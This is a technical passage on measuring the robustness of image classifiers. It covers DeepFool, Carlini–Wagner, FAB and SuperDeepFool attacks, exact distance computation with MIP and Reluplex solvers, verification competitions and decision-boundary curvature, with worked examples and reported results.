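$$x^{(i+1)} = x^{(i)} - \frac{s(x^{(i)})}{\|\nabla s(x^{(i)})\|_2^2}\, \nabla s(x^{(i)}) .$$

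DeepFool stops at the first point whose label differs from the original input's. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then multiply the whole perturbation by 1.02, because the steps often converge to the boundary without crossing it.

With a single input variable, the update reduces to $x - s(x)/s'(x)$, which is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. With thousands of input variables, the linearised equation has infinitely many solutions, and DeepFool takes the one closest to the current point. Numerical analysts call this the normal flow method. It is designed to find some zero of the function. After the first step, the update no longer uses the original image, so nothing keeps the search close to it.

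### The nearest face of a polyhedron

With more than two classes, the network keeps its original answer $k_0$ as long as the logit $z_{k_0}$ is higher than every other logit. If the logits are affine, each rival class $k$ contributes one hyperplane, where $z_k = z_{k_0}$. Together these hyperplanes enclose the region with label $k_0$, which is a polyhedron, and the shortest way out is through its nearest face. DeepFool computes the distance to each hyperplane,

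$$d_k = \frac{z_{k_0}(x) - z_k(x)}{\|w_k\|_2}, \qquad w_k = \nabla z_k(x) - \nabla z_{k_0}(x),$$

picks the class with the smallest $d_k$, and steps a distance $d_k$ along $w_k$. The face it picks need not belong to the runner-up. If the correct class leads one rival by 1 and the gap closes at a rate of 2, that rival's hyperplane is 0.5 away. Another rival that trails by 3 but catches up at a rate of 10 is only 0.3 away.

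In a real network the faces are curved, so DeepFool builds a new polyhedron at every point it reaches and may target a different class each time. Comparing all the classes requires a gradient for each, which takes a lot of computation when there are a thousand classes. The version described in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) therefore lets users set how many classes to test. It also limits the number of iterations and guards against vanishing updates.

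The same procedure works in other norms if the dual norm of $w_k$ replaces $\|w_k\|_2$. For $\ell_\infty$, the distance is the lead divided by $\|w_k\|_1$, and the step changes every pixel by that amount, in the direction given by the sign of its entry in $w_k$. This is a sign step like FGSM's, except that DeepFool computes its size for each image and recomputes the gradient after each step.

### Where the steps go wrong

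Suppose the score is $s(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$ and the starting point is $(2, 0)$. The boundary is a circle of radius 1, so the true distance is 1. At the start the score is 3 and the gradient is $(4, 0)$, so the first step has length $3/4$ and ends at $x_1 = 1.25$. There the score is 0.5625 and the gradient is $(2.5, 0)$, so the second step ends at 1.025, and the third ends at about 1.0003. The score gets flatter towards the boundary, so each tangent reaches zero before the score does, and the label never changes. Multiplying the total perturbation by 1.02 moves the last point across the boundary to about 0.98 and gives an estimated distance of 1.02, which is 2% too long.

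The steps in this example shrink very quickly, as expected from Newton's method. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, prove that two-class DeepFool converges to the boundary if the gradient changes gradually and never becomes too short, and the boundary is near enough. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance and its length is at least $\zeta$, a step of length $t$ leaves a score of at most $\beta t^2/2$, so the next step has length at most $\beta t^2 / (2\zeta)$. In the example, both constants are 2 outside the circle, so each step is at most half the square of the one before, and the actual lengths are 0.75, 0.225, 0.025 and 0.0003. ReLU networks don't meet the smoothness condition, because their gradient jumps from one linear region to the next. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the search ends at some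 point on the boundary, and that point may be far from the nearest boundary point.

The next example uses $s(x) = 4 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$ and starts at $(1, 0)$. The boundary is a circle of radius 2, and the true distance is again 1. The score is 3 and the gradient is $(-2, 0)$, so the first step has length 1.5 and ends at $(2.5, 0)$, past the boundary. The label has changed, so DeepFool stops with an estimate of 1.5, or 1.53 after the multiplication.

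The error here came from the score, which falls faster and faster along the step. The direction was exactly right, and the boundary's curvature caused no error. The score $2 - \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ has the same boundary but falls at a constant rate along the path, so with this score DeepFool's first step ends exactly at $(2, 0)$. Moving back along the perturbation until the label is about to change corrects errors of this kind with little computation.

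An error in direction is harder to correct. Consider the score $s(x) = x_2 e^{x_1}$, whose boundary is the line $x_2 = 0$, and start at $(0, 1)$. The nearest boundary point is $(0, 0)$, straight down. But the gradient at the start is $(1, 1)$, because moving left also lowers the score, so the first step goes diagonally to $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The next two steps end at $(-0.7, 0.1)$ and roughly $(-0.71, 0.001)$. The search ends almost exactly on the boundary, but the perturbation has length 1.23, while the shortest possible has length 1. Shortening the perturbation along the same direction would only leave the point on the original side of the line.

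Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the shortest perturbation, but they believed that it gave a good approximation because the perturbations it found were so small.

### What DeepFool measured in 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. tested DeepFool on six networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they divided the $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation by the $\ell_2$ length of the image, then averaged these ratios over the test set. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations.

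| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | Search by Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – |

On GoogLeNet, a perturbation with about one five-hundredth of the image's $\ell_2$ norm was enough on average to fool the network. The comparison with FGSM overstates DeepFool's advantage, because FGSM had to use the same budget for every image, set to fool the network on 90% of them, and because its sign step suits the $\ell_2$ norm poorly. On the four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's in $\ell_2$, but about two to three times as large when the researchers ran DeepFool in its $\ell_\infty$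 form and measured both attacks in that norm. The $\ell_\infty$ ratios still include the effect of the shared budget.

The search by Szegedy and colleagues is a fairer comparison, since it also looks for a short perturbation of each image. DeepFool's perturbations were shorter on all four networks tested with both methods, but only by 4% to 23%. DeepFool had a larger advantage in speed, taking 0.05 to 1.1 seconds per image, while the older search took at least 30 times as long. This speed made it practical to measure distances on ImageNet, which nobody had done for large classifiers before.

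### Can a poor attack mislead?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether the choice of attack matters when training a network on the attack's output. They trained each of the four smaller networks for five more epochs (passes through the training data) on perturbed images only, at half the previous learning rate. They computed the perturbations once and reused the same images in every epoch. This differs from adversarial training, which generates new perturbations against the network's current weights.

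Training on DeepFool images increased the measured distance by about 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on Network in Network. Training on FGSM images sometimes reduced the distance, and it raised the error on ordinary test images every time. On Network in Network, the error rose from 11.5% to 21.2% with FGSM images but fell slightly, to 11.2%, with DeepFool images. However, DeepFool may have contributed little to the gains in accuracy. Training on its images lowered the CIFAR-10 LeNet's error from 22.6% to 20.0%, but an earlier version of the paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reports that one extra epoch on unaltered images lowered it to 20.5%.

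They suspected that the FGSM images did harm because the perturbations were too large. To check, they doubled and tripled the length of DeepFool's perturbations before training on them, and the resulting network became less robust. A digit 1 with a greatly magnified perturbation can look like a 7, so training the network to call it a 1 teaches it something false. The result supports their explanation, but other differences between the two attacks may also have contributed.

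In their last experiment, they trained Network in Network on FGSM images with a learning rate 90% lower than before. After each epoch, they used both DeepFool and FGSM to estimate its robustness relative to the original network. By DeepFool's estimate, robustness fell after the first extra epoch. FGSM's estimates did not show this fall and exaggerated the later improvement. They concluded that an imprecise attack can mislead researchers about a network's robustness.

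The experiment shows that the two attacks can lead to different conclusions about whether training helped. FGSM was at a particular disadvantage because the network had just trained on FGSM images and may have learned to resist that one kind of step. DeepFool's result is more credible because its perturbations are shorter and so give a tighter upper bound on the distance. But a comparison between two networks also depends on whether the attack overestimates both distances by the same factor. If DeepFool's perturbations were 10% too long on one network and 100% too long on another, the comparison could be misleading in the same way.

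### Carlini and Wagner: distance plus a penalty

Later attacks spend more computation to find shorter perturbations. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, gave up projections and turned the problem into one that a general-purpose optimiser can handle. For a chosen target class $t$, their $\ell_2$ attack minimises

$$\|r\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x+r) - z_t(x+r),\; 0\Big).$$

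The first term keeps the perturbation short. The second penalises the perturbation until the target class has the highest logit. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two. Suppose the image has one pixel, the target class's logit is 1 below the highest, and each unit of change to the pixel closes the gap by 1. For a change of size $r$, the attack then minimises $r^2 + c \cdot \max(1 - r, 0)$. If $c = 1$, the minimum is at $r = 0.5$ and the label doesn't change. If $c$ is 2 or more, the minimum is at $r = 1$, the exact distance to the boundary.

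In this example any larger $c$ works equally well, but with a real network a large $c$ makes the optimiser move quickly towards the target class and do little to keep the perturbation short. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest $c$ that succeeds. When they compared possible penalties, they tried 20 values of $c$ for each image and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each value. They also suggest starting from several random points near the image, since a single search can get stuck in a local minimum. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, they write its value as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(v) + 1)$ and optimise $v$ without constraints.

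The choice of penalty made a large difference. A penalty based on the training loss had a gradient of about $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial image, so a $c$ large enough to start the search was far too large by the end. A penalty based on logits avoids this problem. On MNIST, the average distance to the easiest wrong class was 1.94 with the logit penalty and 2.46 with the loss penalty. With the logit penalty, the hardest wrong class was 6.03 away on average, about three times as far as the easiest. DeepFool can't measure this range because it always moves toward the class that appears nearest.

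Carlini and Wagner also measured the target class's logit along straight lines from 1,000 test images in each of two datasets to their adversarial copies. The logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. This helps explain how DeepFool can reach the boundary in two or three steps, but it is weak evidence that those steps have the right length. In the example with $4 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, the score's correlation with position between the start and the boundary is $-0.996$, yet DeepFool's first step is 50% too long.

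### FAB: projecting the original image as well

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, an attack that uses the same hyperplanes as DeepFool. It differs first in how it handles pixel limits. DeepFool projects onto the hyperplane and then clips any pixel outside the allowed range, which can move the point off the hyperplane again. Suppose two pixels have values 1 (the maximum) and 0.4, and the boundary is where they add up to 1.6. The projection is $(1.1, 0.5)$, and clipping changes it to $(1, 0.5)$, which adds up to only 1.5. FAB looks for the closest point that is both on the hyperplane and within the pixel limits, which is $(1, 0.6)$.

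At each step, FAB projects both the current point and the original image onto the same hyperplane, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. The original's projection gets more weight when the current point is further from the hyperplane, up to a cap of 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the example with $x_2 e^{x_1}$, both DeepFool and FAB reach $(-0.5, 0.5)$ after one step. DeepFool then goes to $(-0.7, 0.1)$. The original point's projection is $(-0.5, 0)$, so with a weight of 0.1 on it, FAB goes to $(-0.68, 0.09)$, apart from a small extrapolation that helps it cross the boundary.

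A single such correction is slight, but FAB doesn't stop when the label changes. It records the perturbation, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues, following the boundary towards closer points. At the end it searches the line between the original image and the best adversarial one for the point where the label changes. It can also restart from random points near the original.

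Croce and Hein ran the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, some trained to resist attacks, and computed robust accuracy at five $\ell_2$ budgets for each. Robust accuracy averaged 56.1% under DeepFool, 45.1% under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. FAB with ten restarts gave 36.4%, so repetition explains little of the difference. In one case DeepFool's robust accuracy was 91.4 percentage points higher than the best attack's, because DeepFool failed on nearly all the images for which another attack could fool the network within the same budget.

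FAB wasn't always the strongest attack. On a reduced version of ImageNet, an attack that takes many small gradient steps within a fixed limit on perturbation size averaged 31.8%, against 33.2% for FAB and 45.7% for DeepFool. That attack needs a separate run for each limit, while one run of FAB covers them all.

### SuperDeepFool: turning towards the boundary normal

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues checked whether DeepFool's perturbations end on the boundary and meet it at a right angle, as the shortest ones do. They first shrank the perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18 network. Many still fooled the network at well below full length, and the success rate dropped sharply only at around 90%. DeepFool had therefore often overshot the boundary, as in the example where it reported a distance of 1.5 instead of 1.

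The second test measured the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its endpoint, which is perpendicular to the boundary there. For a shortest perturbation, the cosine of this angle is 1. DeepFool's perturbations had a cosine of 0.89 on the small LeNet, but 0.14 on ResNet-18 (an angle of about 82 degrees) and 0.21 on the larger WRN-28-10. On both modern networks, the perturbations were far from perpendicular to the boundary.

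Their attack, SuperDeepFool, adds one correction. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, at a point $\tilde{x}$, and computes there the difference $w$ between the gradients of the new class's logit and the old one's. It then keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along $w$:

$$x \leftarrow x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x_0) \cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w ,$$

where $x_0$ is the original image. If the new point still has the original label, DeepFool starts again from there, and the cycle continues until a corrected point has a different label. In the example with $x_2 e^{x_1}$, the gradient near the boundary points almost straight up. A single correction therefore removes nearly all of the sideways movement, and the length falls from 1.23 to about 1.005.

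Each correction shortens the perturbation but can also pull the point back from the boundary, which may be why correcting too often gives worse results. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the median length was 0.15 for DeepFool, 0.13 with one correction after every DeepFool step, 0.14 with three corrections after every step, and 0.10 when DeepFool ran until it reached the boundary before correcting. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) similarly reach the boundary quickly and then shorten the perturbation while moving along it.

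The following table gives median $\ell_2$ perturbation lengths from experiments by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets. The third network was trained on perturbed images.

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | FAB | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 (14) | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.11 (100) | 0.09 (25) |
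| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 (23) | 0.21 (82,667) | 0.10 (900) | 0.09 (37) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, defended | 1.36 (34) | 1.17 (52,000) | 0.81 (900) | 0.80 (49) |

The cosine rose too, from 0.14 to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and from 0.21 to 0.80 on WRN-28-10. Because these values are still below 1, even SuperDeepFool's perturbations aren't quite the shortest possible. On a defended MNIST network, its median perturbation size was 1.37, compared with 5.31 for DeepFool and 1.26 for ALMA, a slower attack that used about 20 times as many gradients as SuperDeepFool.

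The small gaps between SuperDeepFool and FAB should be treated with caution, because inventors of an attack may run its rivals with poor settings. The gap to DeepFool is harder to dismiss, because a shorter perturbation that changes the label proves that the longer one wasn't minimal. The exact size of the gain is less certain, since the same researchers report 0.19 rather than 0.26 for DeepFool on a WRN-28-10 for CIFAR-10 in a separate test of line search. Moving back along each perturbation to the boundary reduced that to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool reached 0.09 with the same refinement. So most of DeepFool's error on this network came from the direction, which line search can't correct.

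This error also affects comparisons between networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Measured with DeepFool, the median distance to the boundary was 0.40 without pooling and 0.90 with it. The distance rose only from 0.16 to 0.21 when measured with SuperDeepFool, and from 0.18 to 0.25 with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Pooling increased the estimated distance under all three attacks, but a researcher who used only DeepFool would have concluded that it more than doubled the distance.

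## How close do attacks come to the true distance?

Comparing attacks shows which one finds the shortest perturbation, but not how much shorter a perturbation could be. To measure that gap, researchers need the true distance to the decision boundary, which they can compute for small ReLU networks.

### Computing the exact distance

A ReLU network is affine once we fix which hidden units are on and which are off. Finding the nearest input with a different label is then a linear program in the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm, which a computer can solve quickly. The difficulty is that a network with 72 hidden units has up to $2^{72}$ on/off combinations, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

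Solvers avoid checking every combination. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each unit with an on/off variable $a$ and four inequalities. Let $t$ be the number entering the unit and $h = \max(t, 0)$ its output, and suppose that $t$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. Then

$$h \geq 0, \qquad h \geq t, \qquad h \leq u\,a, \qquad h \leq t - l(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

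If $a = 1$, the second and fourth inequalities force $h = t$. If $a = 0$, the first and third force $h = 0$. For example, when $l = -2$, $u = 3$ and $t = 1$, setting $a = 0$ would require $h$ to be both at most 0 and at least 1, so $a$ must be 1 and $h = 1$.

The solver combines these constraints, for all the units, with the equations for the network's affine layers, the limit on the perturbation and the condition that another class gets a higher logit. Any solution is an adversarial input within the radius, and if there is no solution, no such input exists.

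The solver searches for a solution by branch and bound. It first lets every $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem easy but also allows outputs the network can't produce, so in the example the output could now be anything from 1 to 1.8. If this looser problem has no solution, neither does the real one, and the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver picks a unit and considers $a = 0$ and $a = 1$ separately. It keeps splitting until it has ruled out every branch or found a real adversarial input.

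Tjeng and colleagues' solver can also minimise the distance directly. Other solvers only determine whether an adversarial input exists within a given radius. One example is Reluplex, which uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a combination of logical search and arithmetic. Finding the distance with these solvers takes a binary search. It starts with zero as the lower limit and the length of an attack's perturbation as the upper limit, and tests the radius halfway between. If the solver finds an adversarial input, the upper limit drops to that radius, and if it proves that none exists, the lower limit rises to it. Starting from an upper limit of 0.042, six halvings narrow the range to less than 0.001.

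### Why the exact problem is hard

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial input within a given radius is NP-complete. It extends an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues about more general properties of networks. Checking a proposed adversarial input is fast, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

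The proof uses ReLU units to compute logical formulas. Let an input of 1 mean true and 0 mean false. The expression $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$ equals 0 when $x_2$ is true and the other two are false, and 1 in every other case. It therefore computes the clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". A network can be built to combine many such clauses and change its label only at inputs that satisfy all of them. Finding an adversarial input then means solving 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem.

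This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be much easier. The solver's work depends heavily on how many units can switch on or off within the radius. If a unit's input stays positive for every allowed perturbation, the unit is always on, and the solver needs no on/off variable for it. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 units at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1. The first was trained with certified training, which minimises a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss. On average, the solver couldn't fix the state of 121 of its units in advance and took 3.5 seconds per image. The second was adversarially trained, and the averages rose to 546 units and 136 seconds.

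### Ten digits, nine targets

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to test Carlini and Wagner's attack. Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 hidden units, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. For each of ten test images and each of the nine other digits, they looked for the shortest perturbation that would make the network classify the image as that digit. This gave 90 problems per norm, and they repeated the test on an adversarially trained copy of the network. The table covers only the problems that Reluplex finished.

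| Training and norm | Problems solved | Attack's mean distance | Exact mean distance | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, $\ell_1$ | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_1$ | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The $\ell_1$ norm was harder for Reluplex because the encoding adds a ReLU constraint for each of the 784 pixels. Excluding the row with only six solved problems, Carlini and colleagues conclude that the attack often came within 6.6% to 13% of the optimum. These figures appear to be the table's reductions recalculated as percentages of the exact distance instead of the attack's distance.

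Some errors were much larger than the average. In many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. Starting the attack from random points near the image helped little, but a small step towards the true solution was enough for the attack to find it. Errors also clustered by image. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact $\ell_\infty$ distances were 21% to 47% shorter than the attack's.

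To test adversarial training, Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 $\ell_\infty$ problems that Reluplex solved on both networks. The mean exact distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165. They call this an average increase of 423%, but 0.165 is 4.2 times 0.039, an increase of 323%. The attack's estimates rose by a similar factor, 4.3, from 0.042 to 0.18, because it overestimated the distance by a similar proportion on both networks. In seven of the 35 problems, adversarial training reduced the distance, by 12.8% on average.

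Each solved problem proves, for one image, target class and network, that no future attack can find a perturbation shorter than the one the search found by more than the search's tolerance of 0.001. A few such proofs are enough to refute the claim that adversarial training merely blocked known attacks on this network.

These results are not enough to estimate the attack's average error on MNIST. The 90 problems come from only ten images, and errors cluster by image, so the problems carry less information than 90 independent ones would. The solved problems also aren't a random selection. For the ordinary network in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 on the solved problems but 0.063 on all 90, so Reluplex tended to finish when the boundary was close. Results from a network with 72 hidden units are also weak evidence about networks with millions.

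### Attacked and proven accuracy

Tjeng and colleagues checked far more images by testing only whether each was vulnerable at a fixed budget. They compared their solver with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps within the budget. The next table shows four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained with certified training for its own budget. The solver determined whether every test image was vulnerable, so the last column is the exact robust accuracy.

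| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |

At a budget of 0.1, PGD missed 27 vulnerable images out of 10,000. At 0.4 it missed 976, about one in six of the images that had seemed robust.

An attack can overestimate distances and still give nearly the right robust accuracy. Suppose it overestimates every distance by 10%. At a budget of 0.1, it then misses only the images whose true distance is between 0.091 and 0.1. If few images lie in that range, the error in robust accuracy is small. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was much more likely to miss an image whose true distance was close to the budget. An attack that seems accurate at one budget may therefore do badly at another if more images have true distances close to it.

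When the solver runs out of time, it gives only a range for the true robust accuracy. For an adversarially trained convolutional network at a budget of 0.1, that range was 92.79% to 95.79%, while accuracy under PGD was 95.90%.

### The error of each attack

Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger study than Carlini and colleagues. They used Tjeng and colleagues' solver to compute $\ell_\infty$ distances for 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. For each dataset, they trained each of three small architectures in three ways, which gave nine networks. The following table shows how much each attack overestimated the mean distance, averaged over the nine networks.

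| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11% | 19% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 18% | 11% |
| DeepFool | 22% | 6% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 19% | 509% |
| FGSM | 44% | 32% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| Shortest result from all attacks | 4.1% | 2.2% |

FGSM did much better in Marro and Lombardi's tests than in the 2015 comparison with DeepFool. Marro and Lombardi measured in $\ell_\infty$ and searched for the smallest successful budget for each image. The 2015 comparison did neither, which put FGSM at a disadvantage.

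DeepFool was the most accurate single attack on Marro and Lombardi's CIFAR-10 networks, although it had done badly compared with SuperDeepFool on much larger networks. Their networks had one or two hidden layers and at most 80,000 parameters, and none classified more than 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. An attack's error on small networks is therefore a poor guide to its error on large ones.

The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image and moves along the boundary towards the original. Its error depended on its settings. The 509% error, a roughly sixfold overestimate of the distance, came from settings meant to make the attack strong, with 5,000 small steps. With 200 larger steps, the error was 51%.

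Marro and Lombardi point out that a predictable error does little harm, since one can correct an attack whose estimates are always 10% too high. The combined attacks' errors were nearly that predictable. On average, a straight-line fit from their estimates explained more than 99% of the variation in true distances. However, fitting the correction requires exact distances, which aren't available for large networks.

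In their results, the combined attacks overestimated the distance more after adversarial training than after ordinary training for all six architectures. The largest difference was on one MNIST architecture, where the overestimate was 8.8% after adversarial training and 4.5% after ordinary training. Using attacks to compare the networks would therefore exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training, but only by about 1% to 4% across the six architectures.

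These errors may be too low, because Marro and Lombardi excluded images for which the solver couldn't prove it had found the shortest perturbation, and attacks may also do worse on those images. On average this removed 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases, but 44% for one CIFAR-10 network. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours.

### How large a network can solvers handle?

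Solvers have improved greatly since Reluplex, and an annual competition compares them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 benchmarks in the main track, up from 16 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound, but for most networks it replaces the linear programs with faster bounds calculated layer by layer on a graphics processor.

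Parameter count is a poor measure of what these tools can handle. The largest network in the 2026 competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks allow only one pixel to change. In Tjeng and colleagues' experiments, the solver ran out of time on 0.31% of images for a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, but the network misclassified 73% of the unaltered images, and those needed no search.

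In 2026, Konstantin Kaulen contributed a benchmark of six image classifiers that he produced with certified training. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided, or 5%. For a CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary accuracy of 83.5%, it proved 66.0% of the images robust at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 and left 6.6% undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider version of the network, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. The narrower network has the higher proven accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust.

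These networks were trained with a method designed to make proofs possible, and the tool checked only one small perturbation budget. Finding exact distances would require several checks per image, some at larger budgets, where more units can switch. Exact distances are still infeasible to compute for large networks with ordinary training.

Even a finished proof may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. Many solvers reason about exact real numbers, but the computer rounds them, so an input very close to the boundary can get different labels on different software. Under new rules described by Ladner and colleagues, a supposed adversarial input refutes another tool's proof only if it works in a fixed reference environment without any numerical tolerance. Solvers can also contain bugs. One benchmark tests for bugs with adversarial inputs designed to be hard for gradient attacks to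 find, and another uses networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with known answers.

### When attacks can only be compared with each other

For networks that exact methods can't handle, researchers compare each attack with the best result from a large collection. *AttackBench* (2024) tests 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks in 815 experiments. It compares each one with a hypothetical attack that combines the strongest results of all those tested, and an attack that matches this reference scores 1. The top attacks in each norm score very close to 1.

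An attack with a low score is inaccurate, but one with a high score may be inaccurate too. If every attack in the collection overestimates the distance by at least 30%, the best of them can still score 1.

Attacks are likely to share errors because most follow gradients of the same network from the same image, and new attacks often reuse parts of old ones. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), for example, introduces an attack that builds on three earlier ones, including FAB. In the worst cases that Carlini and colleagues examined, the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial input for most target classes. Other attacks that follow the same gradient could easily make the same error.

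Marro and Lombardi's results on MNIST show that an estimate can stop improving as attacks are added and still be too large. PGD alone overestimated the distance by 11.0%. Adding Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the error to 8.0%, and adding the Brendel–Bethge attack reduced it to 4.7%. Two more attacks reduced it to 4.1%, and the last two, FGSM and random noise, made no difference. Without the exact distances, a researcher might have concluded that the estimate had reached the true value.

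## What shape is the boundary near a data point?

A minimum-norm attack returns one point on the decision boundary and an estimate of the data point's distance to the boundary. Whether other short perturbations also work depends on the boundary's shape around the point the attack found. If the boundary is nearly flat there, random noise must be very large to cross it. If the boundary curves around the data point in some direction, a step in that direction can cross it, even if the step is parallel to the boundary at the point the attack found. Researchers study this shape by computing the boundary's curvature at the points attacks find and by restricting attacks to chosen directions.

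### Normals and principal curvatures

Let $F = z_k - z_{k_0}$ be the logit of a rival class minus the logit of the image's own class. The boundary between the two classes is where $F = 0$. The gradient $\nabla F$ is perpendicular to the boundary at every point on it, and its direction is called the normal. The directions perpendicular to the normal are tangent to the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs, so the tangent directions form a space of 3,071 dimensions.

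The plane that contains a tangent direction and the normal cuts the boundary along a curve. The boundary's curvature in that direction is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits this curve at the point, or zero if the curve is straight. One can always choose $d-1$ mutually perpendicular tangent directions, called the principal directions, that include those of greatest and least curvature. Their curvatures are the principal curvatures, and the average of these is the mean curvature. On a sphere of radius 5, every such cut is a circle of radius 5, so every principal curvature is 0.2. A cylinder of radius 5 has a principal curvature of 0.2 around its circumference and zero along its length.

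The shape operator combines all these curvatures in one matrix. It maps a small step along the boundary to the resulting change in the normal. On the sphere, a step of length 0.1 in any direction turns the normal by 0.02 radians, so the shape operator multiplies every step by 0.2. On other surfaces the factor depends on the direction. The eigenvectors of the shape operator are the principal directions, and its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures.

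For a tangent direction $v$ of length 1, the curvature is

$$\kappa(v) = \frac{v^\top H v}{\|\nabla F\|_2},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $F$, the matrix of its second derivatives. With $F$ defined as above, positive curvature means that the boundary bends round the image and negative curvature means that it bends away.

The boundary's curvature is different from the Hessian of the loss. Logistic regression, for example, has a flat boundary but a curved loss. The scores $4 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$ and $2 - \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$, from the discussion of DeepFool, have different Hessians but the same circular boundary, with curvature 1/2. Restricting the score's Hessian to tangent directions and dividing by the length of the gradient removes the effect of how steeply the score changes across the boundary.

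The distance to the boundary limits how tightly the boundary can bend around the image. If the nearest boundary point is at distance $D$, no part of the boundary lies inside the ball of radius $D$ around the image. A boundary that bent around the image more tightly than this ball at the nearest point would enter the ball, so the positive curvatures there are at most $1/D$. Negative curvature, where the boundary bends away from the image, has no such limit, because another class's region can form an arbitrarily sharp spike pointing at the image.

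### Attacks in a random subspace

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule holds for attacks confined to a random $m$-dimensional subspace, provided the boundary's curvature is below a limit they gave. When $m = 1$, the attack can only move along one random line, and when $m = d$, it's an ordinary adversarial attack.

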